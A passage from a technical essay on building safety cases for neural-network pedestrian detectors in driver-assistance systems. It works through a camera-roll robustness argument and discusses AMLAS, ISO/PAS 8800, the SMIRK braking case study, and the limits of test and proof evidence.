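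In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) address the amount of computation needed for randomized smoothing, which took 2,000 runs of the network per image in their experiment on ImageNet photographs. They replace most of these runs with a test that needs less computation, and set its threshold using a separate sample of images. Smoothing certified 70% of the images. The test approved 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of which were used to choose the label.

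This saving weakens the guarantee. On average over future images, there is at most a 5% chance that the test approves an answer that a permitted change has altered. This limit holds only if the unaltered images resemble the sample, and it may not hold for every group of images. All the wrong approvals could be for images of children or people in wheelchairs, so a team would have to measure the rate separately for each group.

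The number of images a team can cover also affects whether proofs are the best use of its computing time. If a verifier certifies all of 100 randomly sampled images, it could still fail to certify up to about 3% of similar images, at 95% confidence. If a network passes a test at 175 angles on each of 10,000 independent images, at most about 0.03% of similar images would fail at one of those angles, at the same confidence. The test's bound is a hundred times tighter, but unlike the proofs, it doesn't cover the angles in between. A team could therefore test the large sample first, then run the verifier on a random subset to estimate how often failures occur between the tested angles.

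## Using the results in a safety case

A test result becomes evidence about safety only when someone connects it to a hazard. A safety case makes this connection through a chain of claims. The top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on certain roads. Narrower claims support it, and test reports, proofs and analyses support the narrowest claims. Engineers often draw the chain in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format that also shows the assumptions behind each claim.

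### A worked argument for camera roll

In this example, the radar in a driver-assistance system reports an object ahead, and a neural network then decides from the part of the camera image around the object whether it is a pedestrian. The figures below are invented, and the example assumes a network small enough for a verifier to handle.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car leans in a bend, the network misses a pedestrian in the tilted image, and the car does not brake |
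| System requirement | At up to 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for any pedestrian in its path |
| Requirement on the network | For people who stand or walk 5 to 40 metres away in daylight, wholly inside the frame, the network misses the person in at most 5% of images, even at the worst roll angle between −10° and +10° |
| Property | The network answers "pedestrian" at every angle in this range |
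| Test result | In 298 of 10,000 independent images, the network misses the person at one or more of 175 angles |
| Proof result | For 300 images drawn at random from the other 9,702, a verifier proves the property over the whole range |

The network failed the test on 2.98% of the images, which gives an upper limit of about 3.3% at 95% confidence. The 300 proofs show, at the same confidence, that at most 1.0% of the images that passed could fail at an angle between the tested ones. The two limits add up to about 4.3%, which is below the required 5%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the total is at least 90%.

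The claim holds by a small margin. If the verifier had left three of the 300 images undecided and the team had counted them as failures, the limit from the proofs would have risen to 2.6% and the total to 5.9%. The claim would then have failed without anyone finding another failing angle.

The numbers support the system requirement only if several other claims hold:

- A network that misses at most 5% of images gives the car enough detections to brake in time. The team has to show this on recorded sequences, because the 5% could consist of every image of one person in twenty.
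- The camera never rolls by more than 10°, and a rotated image affects the network in the same way as an image from a tilted camera.
- The software selects the right part of the image at every roll angle. Otherwise, a person far from the centre could end up outside the selected area.
- The images represent the people, roads and light in the operational design domain.
- The car runs the same network, with the same image processing, as the team tested and the verifier analysed.

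*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for such arguments. Its method, AMLAS, has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the verification stage, developers who rely on tests must also argue that the test data can verify the intent of the requirement and that the test platform resembles the one in the vehicle. Developers who rely on a proof must argue that the formal property captures the requirement's intent and that the verifier's model represents the network and its environment. For example, a property that covered only ±5° would not capture the intent of the roll requirement, and a model that omitted image resizing would not represent what the car runs.

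Paterson and colleagues also recommend verification data with more difficult cases than normal driving would contain. This data helps find faults, but it cannot support the 3.3% limit, which requires images in the proportions that occur on the road. The team therefore needs a second sample with those proportions, or must know how much weight to give each kind of image.

### Doubts an assessor should raise

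| Doubt | What to ask for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Roll angles recorded on loaded vehicles in bends, on kerbs and on banked roads | If the camera reaches 15°, the results do not cover the last 5° |
| Validity of the transformation | Real recordings at known roll angles, and people's judgements of a random sample of rotated images | Blur or empty corners may have caused the passes or the failures |
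| Data | The number of different people, drives and places, with separate results for groups such as children and wheelchair users | The limit may not hold for people the images leave out |
| Independence | The names of those who chose the images, and a record of when developers first saw the results | The developers may have adjusted the network to the test |
| Tool errors | Results from a second verifier, and a trial on networks with known faults | A false "proved" may hide a failing angle |
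| Retraining | A digital fingerprint that ties each result to the network file in the car | The results may describe a different network |

The data question alone can overturn the argument. Suppose the 10,000 images come from only 500 encounters with pedestrians, with 20 nearly identical images of each. The test then contains about 500 independent trials with 15 failures. The upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3.3% to about 4.6%, and the total rises to 5.6%.

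Retraining the network invalidates the results, and a new lens, different image compression or softer suspension can do the same. In AMLAS, developers therefore keep a log of deployment assumptions that covers hardware, sensors and software libraries, and check the finished system against it. An assessor should also ask whether the developers trained the network on rotated images, because passing a rotation test is then weaker evidence.

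### From a pedestrian crossing to the training data

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) works out the upper part of such an argument for a car approaching a crossing in the UK. It starts with the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives requirements for the detector from that. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. It must not miss a person in more than one frame out of five, and must locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

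The 50 metres are based on a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by 20 km/h every second. The car then stops in three seconds, and at full speed it would travel 50 metres in that time. Because it slows down as it brakes, it needs only about 25 metres to stop. The other 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds at full speed for detecting the person and reacting. A safety case should state this margin, or another team may assume that the car needs all 50 metres for braking and add a second margin, or remove the first one without noticing.

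Fourteen further requirements concern the data. For example, each labelled box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% too large in any dimension. Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against these requirements. The videos were filmed in North America and Eastern Europe and lacked some types of British crossing. They contained no fog, running pedestrians or people with disabilities, and most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

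A detector trained on this data had a log-average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels high, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These rates average over several detection thresholds, so they cannot show whether the detector meets the limit of one miss in five frames. They also may not cover the right distance, because a 1.8-metre person 50 metres away is only 36 pixels high at the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in the earlier examples. A rotation test on the same videos would have the same gaps, however many angles it covered. Gauerhof and colleagues left the verification of the network to later work.

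### SMIRK, an open safety case for emergency braking

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, extended the safety argument to include tests of a complete system. SMIRK brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and its developers published the software, the data and a full AMLAS safety case. They limited the operational design domain to a rural road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

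When the radar indicates a collision in less than four seconds, a YOLO detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, an autoencoder, then compresses and reconstructs the detected part of the image. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the object as unlike the training data and rejects the detection. Finally, a program checks the detection against rules, such as the rule that pedestrians do not fly. Like the height limit, this rule is a necessary condition.

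The developers used three of the simulator's human figures for training and kept three others for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. A separate company ran the verification. The table shows the results on these images.

| Requirement | Limit applied | Detector alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
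| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Groups of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met every requirement. However, the written requirement allows only 1% of five-frame groups to fail, rather than 3%. By that standard, the detector alone passes, but the complete component, which includes the autoencoder, fails. An assessor should settle such a discrepancy before discussing the result.

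The autoencoder reduced the false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the misses from 210 to 2,972, about nine new misses for each false positive it removed. Some of those false positives were real children whose boxes were too inaccurate to count as correct, so braking for them would have been right. The developers' hazard analysis partly supports the trade-off, because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract sudden unnecessary braking. The trade-off would be much harder to defend in a car without an attentive driver.

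Three further requirements are that the component must detect pedestrians in any upright pose, of any size and of any appearance. These resemble invariances, but the developers checked them by comparing results across groups of images instead of altering images. For pose, the complete component found 96.7% of running pedestrians and 96.5% of walking ones. For size, it found the child in 99.4% of the images where the child was within 80 metres, but it was far less reliable beyond that distance.

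The results for appearance are less reassuring. The autoencoder raised the number of missed images of the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, but raised the number for the woman only from 74 to 87. The complete component missed the worker in 3.8% of images, about 30 times the rate of 0.13% for the woman. Nearly all the new misses within 80 metres were of the worker. Because SMIRK keeps rejecting an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, these misses can also occur in long runs.

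The appearance requirement sets no numerical limit, so the developers could count it as met as long as the overall limits held. A paired comparison would have been stricter. The simulator ran the same 616 scenarios with each figure, so the team could compare the worker and the woman at the same place, speed and distance and count the frames in which SMIRK found only one of them. This invariance check on appearance would need no new images.

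People at the edge of the image were the hardest group to detect. The detector alone missed them in 16% of images, and the complete component missed them in 22%. A rotation test that requires each person to stay wholly inside the frame would exclude these people.

The developers also ran 25 complete driving scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hardly slowed before the impact. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, and SMIRK braked on time in each, so the misses in single images did not lead to a late reaction in these scenarios. But 25 scenarios with timely braking are too few to exclude a failure rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample.

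Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The verification images show only three human figures in one simulated landscape, so having more than 200,000 of them does not make the evidence strong.

### Evidence from body parts and from haze

A developer can also build a network so that its decisions are easier to inspect. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, trains the detector itself to use body parts, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues added their body-part models to a finished detector. For each position in the image, Feifel's network calculates a list of numbers and measures the squared distance between that list and a reference list for each body part. It detects a body part when the distance to that part's reference list is small enough.

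One way to measure whether the network separates the parts well is the silhouette coefficient:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average distance of an example from others of the same part, and b is its average distance from examples of the nearest other part. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the coefficient is 0.75. A value near 1 means the parts form compact, well-separated groups. A network with a high coefficient may still miss some legs, so Feifel's safety argument also relies on detection results, with separate rates for clearly visible pedestrians close to the car.

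Feifel's diagram of the argument marks robustness and uncertainty as open. This matters because in one of the dissertation's examples, a state-of-the-art detector misses a pedestrian directly in front of the car after a little noise is added to the image. Checking how the detector responds to noise or rotation could supply part of the missing evidence.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives an example with stop signs. The network must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and other requirements limit false detections and position errors. Hawkins combines these into a single requirement for a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A single score makes networks easier to compare, but good performance on one requirement can hide poor performance on another. As Hawkins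 points out, the developer therefore has to show that a network scoring at least 0.90 also meets each separate requirement.

The limit on false detections is worded ambiguously. Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the network must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames, but the literal wording could also permit a false detection in up to 99% of them.

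Hawkins checks robustness to fog by adding haze to the images and using DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification. The chosen network keeps the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. This result can support a claim about fog only after someone converts 0.5 into a visibility in metres and compares it with the fog in the operational design domain. Hawkins also wants the network to do at least as well as a competent driver, and checking this requires measuring drivers at the same haze level. The listed conditions include rain, glare and damaged signs but not camera roll, so an assessor should ask why the team left it out.

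### What the frameworks require

AMLAS allows both tests and proofs as evidence. Paterson and colleagues consider proofs useful where complete test coverage is impossible, but too demanding for many industrial networks. They also warn that a mathematically convenient property may no longer be relevant to safety. After approval, AMLAS requires developers to monitor the component in use and watch for changes that undermine the original requirements. In one application of AMLAS, to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed a hazard that the designers had not foreseen. The system classified the tissue correctly but marked too little of it as cancerous.

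ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Hawkins, it requires a pass or fail criterion for every test case, tests of the component alone and in the complete system, and evidence that the component has no unintended functions. If a network meets a requirement for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole system. For example, if a network passes from −6° to +6° but not to ±10°, the system team might lower the vehicle's speed in bends. None of the verification requirements Hawkins lists calls for a formal proof.

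ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails in low sun. Developers verify that the system handles the known hazardous situations and then search for unknown ones. A rotation test belongs mainly to the first task, because the team must already suspect that camera roll is a problem. If the team inspects the failures and finds something unexpected, such as poor detection of people near lampposts, it adds that to the known situations.

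The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods. A team can follow Part 2 to plan and document a proof, but it must derive the range and the acceptable failure rate from its own hazards.

In aviation, the European regulator EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA expects applicants to show that a trained model is stable and robust, and names formal methods as one possible means. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications and invited comments. The US regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap in July 2024 that sets out principles rather than a procedure for approval. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those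 that continue to learn in use. The roll argument could apply only to a fixed system, because a network that changes in use is no longer the one the team tested.

A safety case should name the edition of every document it relies on. This matters particularly for ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO must replace or withdraw this type of specification within six years.

### How much the evidence can carry

In 2019, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, proposed a way to judge the contribution of a single piece of evidence. They write it as an implication:

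E(s) > target ⇒ P(G) > required performance

E(s) is the measurement on a sample s, such as the share of images that pass a rotation test. G is the guarantee the car needs, and P(G) is the probability that it holds for inputs that satisfy the stated assumptions. A team can measure E(s), but it has to argue that the result supports a claim about P(G). Burton and colleagues ask whether the sample can reveal the relevant faults, whether it represents real inputs, whether the measurement correlates with the guarantee, and whether the result extends to inputs outside the sample, including those with unknown causes of failure.

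Burton and colleagues accepted that a proof of robustness is sound for the chosen images, but considered its link to overall performance unclear and saw no established way to extend it to all inputs. In the roll argument, the 300 images were chosen at random, which partly addresses the last objection because it allows a statistical statement about similar images. That statement does not cover people or roads that the sample leaves out.

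An experiment on a network trained on street scenes shows how an ordinary test can miss a cause of failure. The researchers selected parts of the network that responded to the lower half of the body. These parts were active for about 80% to 85% of pedestrians, but for 25% or fewer once the researchers had masked the legs. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on visible legs. The result suggests a further test in which parked cars or prams hide the legs while the camera also rolls.

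Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give much less weight to evidence about the network itself. They say failures in critical computer systems typically have to be rarer than one in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this, because it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Conventional engineering makes up for this with a thorough understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a trained network. They also argue that robustness, the property usually checked, "is not the topic we really care about", because what matters is accurate perception.

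One proposal is to surround the network with simpler systems, called guards, that check its actions and intervene. This works well for a drone that has to stay within a certain area, because a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and turn it back. Guarding a car is more difficult, because the guard must detect where the other road users are. A simple emergency brake may be easier to assure, but it covers only some hazards and reacts abruptly. A more capable guard needs machine learning to perceive the road, so its developers must also assure that perception.

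Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this dilemma and look to several different layers of protection. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands. But some scenes are difficult for every system. If the second system fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times more often. Camera roll is a likely common cause, because a leaning car tilts all its cameras at once.

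The dilemma is also the best reply to their scepticism about evidence from the network. As long as a car's guard needs machine learning to detect pedestrians, someone has to measure how well it detects them. Layers also reduce what each part has to achieve. The miss rate claimed in the roll argument is at most 5%, and about 60 independent trials without a failure would be enough to support that claim.

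Bloomfield and Rushby add that robustness guarantees do not yet extend to the object detectors in self-driving cars. This is still true for camera roll, so a team with a full-size detector has to rely on tests.

The two approaches combine in what Bloomfield and Rushby call safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to show whether a supporting claim still holds. For camera roll, the car could count how often a tracked pedestrian disappears or changes class while it leans. An increase would be a warning to the team that the network, the camera or the roads no longer match the safety case, perhaps before anyone gets hurt.

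### What an assessor can accept

An assessor can accept a single violation as proof of a defect once people have confirmed that the image is valid and that the failure recurs on the network in the car. The assessor can accept a formal proof for the specified images and range if it covers the whole processing chain and a second verifier confirms the result. The assessor can accept a violation rate as an estimate for the sampled conditions if the team reports its confidence interval and the number of independent images.

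The roll argument as a whole is acceptable only under certain conditions. The car must measure its roll and slow down or warn the driver when the angle exceeds 10°. The team must show on recorded sequences that the misses do not come in long runs, and repeat the tests and proofs after every relevant change. Other evidence must cover people who lie on the road, stand partly behind a car or appear at the edge of the image. If the argument uses simulator results, the team must also compare them with real recordings from the same kind of road.

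The assessor should not accept a passed invariance check as proof that a network recognises pedestrians, or accept a certified rate that counts stable but wrong answers as successes. Results for an earlier version of the network are acceptable for the current one only if the team can show that the change does not affect them. The assessor should not let a team multiply the failure rates of two detectors without evidence that they fail independently. If the team narrowed the range or loosened the tolerance after seeing the failures, it has to fix the limits before repeating the test on new images.
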